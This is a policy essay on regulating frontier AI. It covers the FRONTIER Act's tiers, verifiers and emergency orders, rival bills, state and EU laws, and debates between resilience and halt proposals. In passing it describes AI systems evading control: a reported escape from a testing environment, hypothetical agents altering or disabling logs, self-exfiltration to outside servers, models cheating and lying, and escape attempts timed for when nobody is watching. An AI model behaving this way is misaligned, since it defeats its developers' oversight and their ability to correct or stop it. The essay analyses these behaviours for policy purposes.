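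The fullest American version of the idea is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four cosponsors on July 23. Trahan said it would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Another sponsor, Erin Houchin, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

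### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The strongest powers in the FRONTIER Act depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help, beyond what is publicly available, with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acting with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

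Help with weapons is misuse, and evading control is usually misalignment. Unsupervised conduct could be either, because a criminal might set an AI agent loose on a hospital's computers, or the agent might break in while pursuing a goal of its own. Officials could therefore act without first deciding whether an incident was misuse or misalignment, which they might not know early on.

Of the four imagined blackouts, the definition covers the one caused by the hacker, if the model gave help that was not publicly available. It probably also covers the one caused by the agent that altered its logs, because that agent was evading the grid company's control. The agent that burned out a line because it lacked maintenance records fits none of the three descriptions, and neither do the power companies that all cut their spare capacity. So the Act deals with misuse and misalignment and leaves mistakes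 and structural risks to other laws.

The reference to crimes may be hard to apply in court. Whether a killing is murder usually depends on what the killer intended, so lawyers would have to decide what it means for a person to have done the same thing as a machine. That raises the question of what an AI system "knows", which the rest of the definition avoids.

### Tiers of developers and the test they must pass

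The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and each includes the duties of the tiers below it. Revenue and spending include those of affiliated companies over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
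| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an independent auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed independent verifier, which reports at least every six months |

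*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a Canary Institute commentary on the bill, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies.

The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The verifier judges whether the framework, and the company's handling of risk more generally, is good enough. The Act sets the standard for that judgment, requiring precautions to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

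This standard would correct one failure that advocates of licensing complain about. Shareholders can ignore most of the $500 billion expected loss from the hypothetical model with a 1 percent chance of causing $50 trillion in damage, while a verifier has to count all of it. But the verifier also has to count everyone's benefits. If the model seemed likely to be worth $600 billion to the public, it would pass on a simple reading of the test. A regulator that capped the probability of disaster below 1 percent would reject the same model.

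The calculation also requires the probability that a model has a harmful goal it has not yet shown, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

### Licensing the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers rather than models. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licenses. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and other methods, its staff's qualifications, how it would prescribe corrections, and how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

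Verifiers could try different methods, and the government would not have to write one examination for all frontier models. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, describes the aim as a competitive marketplace of verifiers. But the developer chooses the verifier, so verifiers may compete by being lenient. The Act leaves most of the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary, and it requires an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers are still independent.

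A lenient verifier mainly risks losing its license. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models that the verifier approved fall short of the standard, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The Act protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless an injured person can prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might keep its license for years before anyone found out.

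When a verifier finds a weakness, it sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy, leaving out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. A developer that fails to answer faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Act does not itself penalize a developer that answers and declines the advice, though the Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory.

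Large developers may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement is a form of registration rather than licensing, since the statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contact details, and the Under Secretary cannot reject it on the grounds that a model seems unsafe.

### An emergency order from start to finish

Suppose a verifier discovers that a model has been copying itself from its developer's computers to outside servers, and concludes that this poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act requires the verifier to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may also act on information from anyone else.

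The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip these steps if the danger is too imminent. The order can suspend the model or set conditions on its users, purposes or safeguards, and it can apply to development and internal use as well as release. It takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, it also covers altered versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs.

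The developer has 10 days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, so the decision could come as late as day 40. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. However, the Secretary also makes the decision and may appoint the hearing officer, so the hearing is hardly independent.

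The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, or seven days after the decision if that is sooner. To keep the model stopped, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding that gives facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. One emergency could therefore stop a model for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to justify the order again. The Secretary can renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time. The Secretary must lift the order earlier if the developer meets its conditions or the risk has passed.

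No court may review a provisional order until a final order has replaced it, except on claims that the law is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, it seems that no court would ever consider whether it had been justified. The Secretary could not then issue another on the same facts, which limits abuse but doesn't compensate a company that has lost 45 days of business. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but filing the case does not suspend the order.

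Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Act would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls like those of June 2026 for that purpose.

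### Regulating companies rather than models

Ball and Ramakrishnan give a more general reason not to examine models one at a time. Regulators can examine drugs individually because a drug, once shipped, seldom becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does later. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American law largely regulates banks as institutions. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI resembles banking, and that a law should apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on advanced AI, for example $1 billion a year. They argue that legislatures can track spending more easily than the technical properties of models, including the amount of computing used in training.

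Some of the risks they describe would not show up in any one model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method that a company failed to protect. A company might also own a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with it. An examiner could reasonably approve each one, but someone might misuse the two together to get help that neither could give alone. If a company used a misaligned model to train its successors or monitor the company's security, the fault would spread well beyond that model.

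They also warn against making regulation depend on the discovery of a dangerous property. If a company came under heavy regulation for finding deception in a model, it would have a reason not to look for it. Under a spending rule, a company has the same duties whatever its tests reveal.

These are good arguments against a license that covers only a single model, but not against licensing a company, as governments do with banks. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their proposal is compatible with either strict or light requirements. The FRONTIER Act borrows from both the model-based and company-based approaches. It uses training computation to decide which developers it covers and money to decide how much each must do, and its emergency orders still apply to particular models.

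### Other versions in Washington

Anthropic has drafted a bill in which a judge, rather than a cabinet secretary, would decide whether to suspend a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* described the draft in October 2026, based on a Politico report. The thresholds are again $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. This list is shorter than the FRONTIER Act's but still covers both misuse and misalignment. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

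The proposals differ mainly in timing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model stops first and a court may review the case weeks later, while under Anthropic's draft a judge reviews the case before the order. Having a judge review the case first protects a company from a mistaken or hostile official, and Anthropic had reason to care about that after the June export controls. But even a few days' delay might matter a great deal if a model had already escaped. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reported.

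Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized what Reuters had learned about it by mid-September. Developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. If officials could block a release without showing an imminent danger, and developers began waiting for their decision, the result would be close to licensing.

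The Senate bill may also do less about misalignment. Semafor reported that Cruz described his aim as legislation on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which are mostly dangers of misuse. Klobuchar spoke more broadly of the risks AI systems pose.

### California, New York and the European Union

Some of these duties already exist in law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, defines catastrophic risk so similarly that its sponsors evidently borrowed from SB 53. Developers in California must also report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. SB 53 protects employees who disclose serious dangers and, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill, imposes monetary penalties on companies that break the commitments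 in their frameworks. California therefore has much less power over a company that committed to little in the first place, and the law gives no official the authority to stop a model.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without a licensing agency, and been held accountable afterward. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

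The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. It applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply, but companies may show compliance in other ways. Signatories must write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They must always consider the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They set their own acceptable level of risk but must justify it.

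The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Europe does not license general-purpose models, but the Commission does not need to show that a catastrophe is imminent, so it can step in much earlier than the Secretary of Commerce could under the FRONTIER Act.

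These laws have much in common. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in several American states and abroad, that developers should be required to implement and publish safety frameworks. The main disagreement is about what governments should be able to do when a framework is inadequate.

### Does the government act too late?

A supporter of licensing could object that under the FRONTIER Act the developer chooses its own risk thresholds, decides whether its model has crossed them, and releases the model if satisfied. The government can overrule the developer only when the danger is imminent.

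The licensing agency kept Heron, the hypothetical model that turned off a log in three of 400 test tasks, from running unattended until its developer could explain the three cases. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could release Heron the same day, as long as it published its assessment. It would not have to report the three cases as a safety incident, because the Act exempts deception in tests designed to provoke it. A verifier might recommend restrictions, but the developer could reject them. The Secretary could intervene only by finding that the three cases amounted to an imminent risk of mass death or a billion dollars in damage, which few Secretaries would try to do.

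*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, which welcomes the bill overall, identifies further gaps. The Secretary does not have to act on a warning. Only verifiers must refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, and only the top tier has verifiers. The Under Secretary would have no Senate confirmation, no fixed term and no money appropriated for the work, and could not subpoena documents after an incident, but could order an extra assessment for very large developers. The commentary also observes that a developer can reduce the number of escapes it has to report either by making a model that doesn't try to escape or by teaching the model to try only when nobody is watching.

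The Act's defenders have a reasonable answer about thresholds. The Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. The requirements must address each element of a framework, including the thresholds, so they could set a minimum standard for thresholds, although a timid Under Secretary might require only that each company have one. The verifier also applies the statutory test of benefits against risks and can find a company's thresholds too lax.

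The text gives the Secretary more freedom over when to act than the word "imminent" suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, this means the risk must be present or impending, but the disaster may still be some way off. A court might well reject that reading, because it would make the word "imminent" add almost nothing. If a court accepted it, the Secretary could act much earlier, but would also regain most of the discretion that the approach is meant to remove.

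A further reply is that a licensing agency would have no better evidence, since it would run the same tests on Heron and find the same three logs missing. This is true, but licensing makes the developer wait while the evidence is unclear, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the model go into use while everyone tries to learn more.

That seems acceptable for many kinds of misuse, because the Secretary can narrow an order much as an agency can narrow a license. It is riskier for misalignment, where the early signs may look trivial and the first clear sign may be a model that has already escaped its developer's control. An emergency order would then be useful only if people could still shut the model down.

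### Where the bills stand

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. Any bill not passed before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In late November, Obernolte still hoped to get the House's summer AI bill passed before the deadline, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

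By then his coauthor was working on a different version. As introduced, the Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. These limits on the states were the most contested part of the Act. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that an earlier draft with broader limits was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that those limits meant it would do more harm than good as written. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the narrower limits, and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

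On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Ten days after the summary's release, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet out.

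Dropping the limits on states may reduce industry support for the bill. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued in December for one standard across all 50 states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections instead of removing them.

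The Senate negotiators' bill and Anthropic's draft still appear to be drafts. Semafor judged in September that the Senate bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress and are likely to press for rules on frontier models. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The laws of California and the European Union are in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

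## The case for regulating uses and strengthening defenses instead

Licensing and the FRONTIER Act both place most of their duties on the companies that develop frontier models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should instead protect people mainly by regulating what they do with AI, sector by sector, and by strengthening the hospitals, power grids and other systems that an attacker or a faulty AI might damage. They describe this strengthening as building resilience, by which they mean a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

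*AI as Normal Technology*, published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, explains the reasoning behind this approach. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. The paper predicts that AI will change the economy over decades, because businesses have to build products around it and reorganize their work. It also argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

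Narayanan and Kapoor accept some licenses. They think the threat of losing a license has helped keep self-driving car companies careful, and that losing one was a big reason Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo. That license covered a single use of AI, and people could see when the cars failed. They admit that social media has turned out worse, because regulators were slow and researchers still dispute how much harm the feeds cause. Regulating uses seems to work best where someone can trace an injury to a product.

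### A license as a single barrier against misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor first argued against licensing models in a 2023 newsletter essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They said that people who want to do harm can ignore the requirement and train a model anyway. The know-how was already public, and they estimated that training Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, cost less than $1 million. They also argued that governments would have to monitor data centers more and more closely as training costs fell, and that licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most.

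Under licensing, a few companies would supply models to everyone else. A security flaw in one model would affect thousands of applications, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If employers all screened résumés with the same model, it might reject the same applicant everywhere. And if someone stole the weights, or a new method made training cheap, a country that had relied on licensing would have little else to protect it.

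Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect developers to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks an employee into giving up a password. The attacker might use AI to search social media for likely victims, then to write each one a persuasive email. The model writing the email often has no way to distinguish a fraud from a sales campaign. Much more information about the user would help, but then the model would hold private data that an attacker could steal. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training, which already work against human attackers.

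Suppose a filter stops 80 percent of phishing emails, browser warnings stop half of the rest, and an extra login step stops 80 percent of what remains. Only 2 percent of the attacks then succeed, or 10 percent if the login step fails completely. A model that turned away 90 percent of phishers would also let 10 percent through if there were no other defenses. With both the model's refusals and the three layers, only 0.2 percent would succeed. The value of layers is therefore a good reason to protect the targets, but it does little to justify leaving models unregulated. These figures also assume that the layers fail independently, and an AI capable enough to get past one may be able to get past them all.

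Phishing is a favorable example for their argument because writing an email is innocent in itself. A request to help a virus escape vaccine immunity is much easier to recognize as harmful. For biological weapons, they rely more on the point that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, some of which governments can control directly.

Guha and colleagues argue similarly that if open models are likely to multiply faster than laboratories able to make pathogens or suppliers of the raw materials, it may be more effective to control the laboratories and suppliers. They also doubted that chatbots added much danger, because they could find substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. That doubt concerned the models of 2023 and is weak evidence about today's, but the advice to regulate whatever is scarce doesn't depend on it.

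### Why ordinary controls might contain misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately, in their 2025 essay, that catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative when we don't know whether the true risk is zero, but could find out. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance, early in 2025, of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

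They think the risk may be zero or close to it, partly because organizations hand over power to AI gradually. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. Any system that took commands too literally would fail in the same way while the stakes were still low.

A deceptive system might pass those early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can test for deception, examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help, and these methods improve as AI does.

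If deception still went undetected, other controls could limit the damage. Without having to approve every action, companies can give a system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install a circuit breaker that stops it when some measurement passes a limit. A simpler and more reliable program can check the work of a more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want such controls anyway, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using.

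Controls like these might well have stopped the imagined grid agent that altered its logs. Extending trust gradually is less reassuring. The imagined coding system from Shah and colleagues was given its permissions because it behaved well while reviewers looked closely, so a cautious company would have granted them too. A trial period can also miss rare faults. The hypothetical Heron had three missing logs in 400 tasks. At that rate, a customer who tried it on 50 tasks would have about a 69 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

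The argument also depends on the forecast that AI will not become much more capable than people using AI. If it does, the people operating the controls may not understand what the AI is doing.

### Two defenses and who would pay for them

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by Kapoor and Narayanan (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), is most concrete about defenses. One proposal is to help schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses find their own security flaws. For example, experts using AI would attack a hospital's computers with its permission and report what they found. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, would cover more than technology companies' products.

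Supporters of this approach cite experience with automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. For years, these tools have been far better than unaided people at finding flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. But a known flaw can do just as much damage until it is fixed. A software company can correct its own code, while a hospital may have to wait for a supplier to do so and then find a time to shut down equipment that patients need.

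They also want better screening of synthetic DNA orders. A supplier would compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and investigate any match before shipping. This protects people whether the buyer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook, but it works only if nearly all suppliers take part. In a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, which Guha and colleagues describe, chatbots gave students the names of suppliers unlikely to screen orders. A law could require screening, but evasion and foreign companies would cause some of the same problems as they would for a licensing law. A screening law might still be easier to enforce, because DNA has to be manufactured and shipped, while a model can be copied in an afternoon.

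Kapoor and Narayanan expect the government to pay for much of this and to coordinate it, with Congress passing the laws and agencies spreading warnings quickly. They don't estimate the cost, and they admit the federal record on resilience has been poor. Large companies can mostly pay for their own security, and some private money is available for the rest. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit tied to OpenAI, says in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it expects to spend heavily on cyber defense for institutions with fewer resources. It also discusses protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures against disease.

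Kapoor and Narayanan say one advantage of resilience is that it imposes no costs on AI companies. The drawback is that a company could profit from a dangerous model while taxpayers and hospitals paid for protection against it. Kapoor and Narayanan have suggested taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, and a similar tax could pay for defenses.

Both defenses would help against a misaligned system that attacked from outside or tried to order a pathogen, but they would help much less if the hospital used that system to guard its computers.

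### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan did not change their conclusion about licensing, but they became more willing to accept other restrictions. In 2025 they listed export controls on hardware among the policies governments should reject. A year later they called controls on chips a modest measure that reasonable people could disagree about. They also said that official testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare, and that limits on access to advanced models might help in the short run.

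They also became less confident about cyberattacks. In 2025 they wrote that better tools for finding flaws tend to favor defenders. In 2026 they thought AI might upset that balance, as the early internet did when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that poorly defended schools and hospitals would be at real risk. They also said that slow adoption is no protection here, because criminals can use a new model without the reorganization a company might need.

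Their estimate of how much time restrictions can gain fell from a few years to a few months. This weakens the case for licensing as a barrier, but it also leaves much less time to build the defenses they prefer.

The 2026 essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal and thought its dangers might justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that an intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, if it restricts people before any harm has been shown, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses the usual process of government. They recalled the US government's attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s. The government later abandoned those attempts, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

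By those standards, a licensing law that Congress debated and passed would be less extraordinary than the export controls the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's models a few weeks after the essay appeared. The point about responsibility also applies mainly to misuse, where a criminal uses the model to do harm and the developer is at most indirectly to blame. The developer is more directly responsible when a model acts on a harmful goal it acquired in training, because the developer trained it.

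### What a licensing agency would struggle with

Guha and colleagues add practical objections that don't depend on AI being a normal technology. Safety tests work best when they imitate how people will use a product, as crash tests imitate common accidents, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. This problem matters less for a license aimed at extreme misuse, because examiners can check whether a model helps with a pathogen without knowing how honest customers will use the model.

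Frequent updates, which Carpenter and Ezell also saw as a problem, would require an agency to decide which changes need a new license. The Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI by October 2022, and has been exploring plans to let manufacturers make certain changes under the original approval. But those devices have narrow purposes, and the agency's reviews are slow. Its median review of a standard drug application took about ten months in 2018.

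The agency might also license the wrong models. A threshold based on computing power would miss small models that had caught up with large ones, while one based on ability would require licenses for more and more models each year. Guha and colleagues prefer reporting of harmful incidents and better oversight of outside auditors, and they advise against creating a single new agency for all of AI.

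Tom Wheeler wants a new agency that would not issue licenses. From 2013 to 2017 he chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he writes that those licenses came to protect their holders more than the public. They were also easy to evade. One unlicensed station the commission shut down consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler thinks free open models would make "pirate AI" possible in the same way.

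He calls Altman's 2023 proposal "two-thirds of the right idea". He would keep the safety standards and the dedicated regulator but drop the license. The standards would cover the effects of AI and apply to every provider, large or small. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet the commission's limits on radio signals no matter how its makers designed it.

Wheeler wants the standards to address both algorithms that escape control and people who use AI to do harm. Standards suit fraud and discrimination, where the effects are fairly plain and already illegal, but a misaligned system may have no visible bad effect until it is hard to stop. People who would ignore a license could also ignore a standard just as easily. They would be harder to find than illegal radio stations, which the Federal Communications Commission can find by their broadcasts, because running a model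 in a basement gives off no signal.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. The group thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users of AI, and that the boldest users set the pace. Hospitals have been slow to adopt official AI tools, but the group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. In July 2025, the chatbot on the social network X called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company took it down briefly, then made it available again to millions of people. Such cases make it harder to believe that badly behaved systems will always fail while the stakes are low.

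The AI Futures writers agree that control measures such as monitoring and limited access are valuable while AI is near the human level, because they give people more time, but doubt that these measures would hold against much more capable AI. Ordinary computer security assumes that you know which programs you can trust. An intelligence agency can't assume that about its staff, so it also has to worry about loyalty. For AI, the equivalent concern is alignment. Adding more defensive AI systems won't help if they are misaligned too.

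The group also rejects the category of speculative risk, arguing that uncertainty about whether a risk is zero doesn't justify treating it as zero. On one forecasting site, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war by 2050 at 16 percent or less, while another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. In early March 2020, some people discounted a coronavirus pandemic because it required unproven assumptions. The group's argument seems right, though Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend research, early warning systems and whistleblower protection. The group supports several of the same policies and calls the two men perhaps "75% allies".

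The AI Futures writers also doubt that spreading powerful AI widely makes a society more resilient. Narayanan and Kapoor favor spreading it so that defenders can use it, but concede that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. The AI Futures writers ask whether a government could impose sanctions on terrorists more quickly through a few large banks or through thousands of cryptocurrencies. But they would rather concentrate on companies, which they expect to reach dangerous capabilities first, than ban open models and leave companies' models alone.

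The biggest disagreement is over whether AI will soon improve itself rapidly by automating AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit that will measure progress toward this, among other things. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call alignment one part of a broad set of defenses. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. But Amodei already attributes much of the recent progress to AI's help in building new models. Both could be true, since AI may speed up most of a researcher's work before it can do all of it well.

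### Can a license be both unenforceable and stifling?

Critics of the 2023 essay noticed an apparent contradiction between its claims that licensing can't be enforced and that it would stifle competition, since licensing can hardly stifle competition if nobody can enforce it.

A licensing requirement can reduce competition and still fail to stop the most dangerous developer. Suppose 20 companies could build a certain model and a new law requires a license. One company ignores the law, 12 give up because applying costs too much, and seven get licenses. The number of companies able to build the model has fallen from 20 to eight, and the one most likely to cause trouble is still among them.

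The value of a licensing law depends on where the harm would come from. If the main danger is a criminal group training its own model, the law does little good. But most criminals use models that other people built, often through companies that obey the law, and license conditions can make those companies check their customers and repair their filters. The objection that bad actors will ignore the rules is even weaker for misalignment, because a well-intentioned developer with every permit can still produce a misaligned model. An unlicensed company could produce one too, though, and a single model escaping might be enough to cause the harm that licensing is meant to prevent.

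Licensing also gets harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Officials can watch a handful of companies with enormous data centers, but not everyone who could later train an equally capable model. Licensing that will eventually fail could still be useful if defenders fix their systems before then. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that defenders would have a few months, and many hospitals would need longer.

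## The case that misalignment calls for a halt or a capability limit

Other critics of licensing think it would permit too much. They consider catastrophic misalignment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative, the main danger, and they doubt that any agency could sensibly license a system more capable than people.

A license presumes that an agency can tell a safe system from an unsafe one and can correct a mistake after approval. For misuse, both assumptions are fairly reasonable. The agency could test the hypothetical Heron's biology filter in advance, for example, and could suspend its biology functions later. But if a system much more capable than people had a harmful goal of its own, examiners might find nothing wrong, and the system might be able to stop anyone from shutting it down.

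The fullest statement of this view is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They reject licensing because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align such a system.

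People who favor a halt or a capability limit point out that nobody writes a model's behavior line by line. Training sets billions of weights automatically, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Developers have also failed to solve easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks and lie about it. The cheating is better evidence of misalignment, because users can trick even a model that has no goals of its own. Harder problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Engineers made flying safe partly by studying crashes, but AI developers might not get the chance to learn from such a failure.

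### What the agreement would prohibit

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. These limits are low compared with the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers only above 10^26 operations, a hundred times the level of the ban. The ban would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could still use existing models, and companies could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

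The middle tier is a form of licensing. Scher and colleagues would let officials approve training runs that are probably too small to produce anything dangerous, but they object to licensing at the frontier, where approval would mean vouching for the goals of a very capable system.

The agreement would also ban some research, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, so nobody would be monitoring it. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they want the ban to cover only work that leads toward superintelligence or undermines verification. Recent evidence supports their worry about algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including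 some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms rather than more computing.

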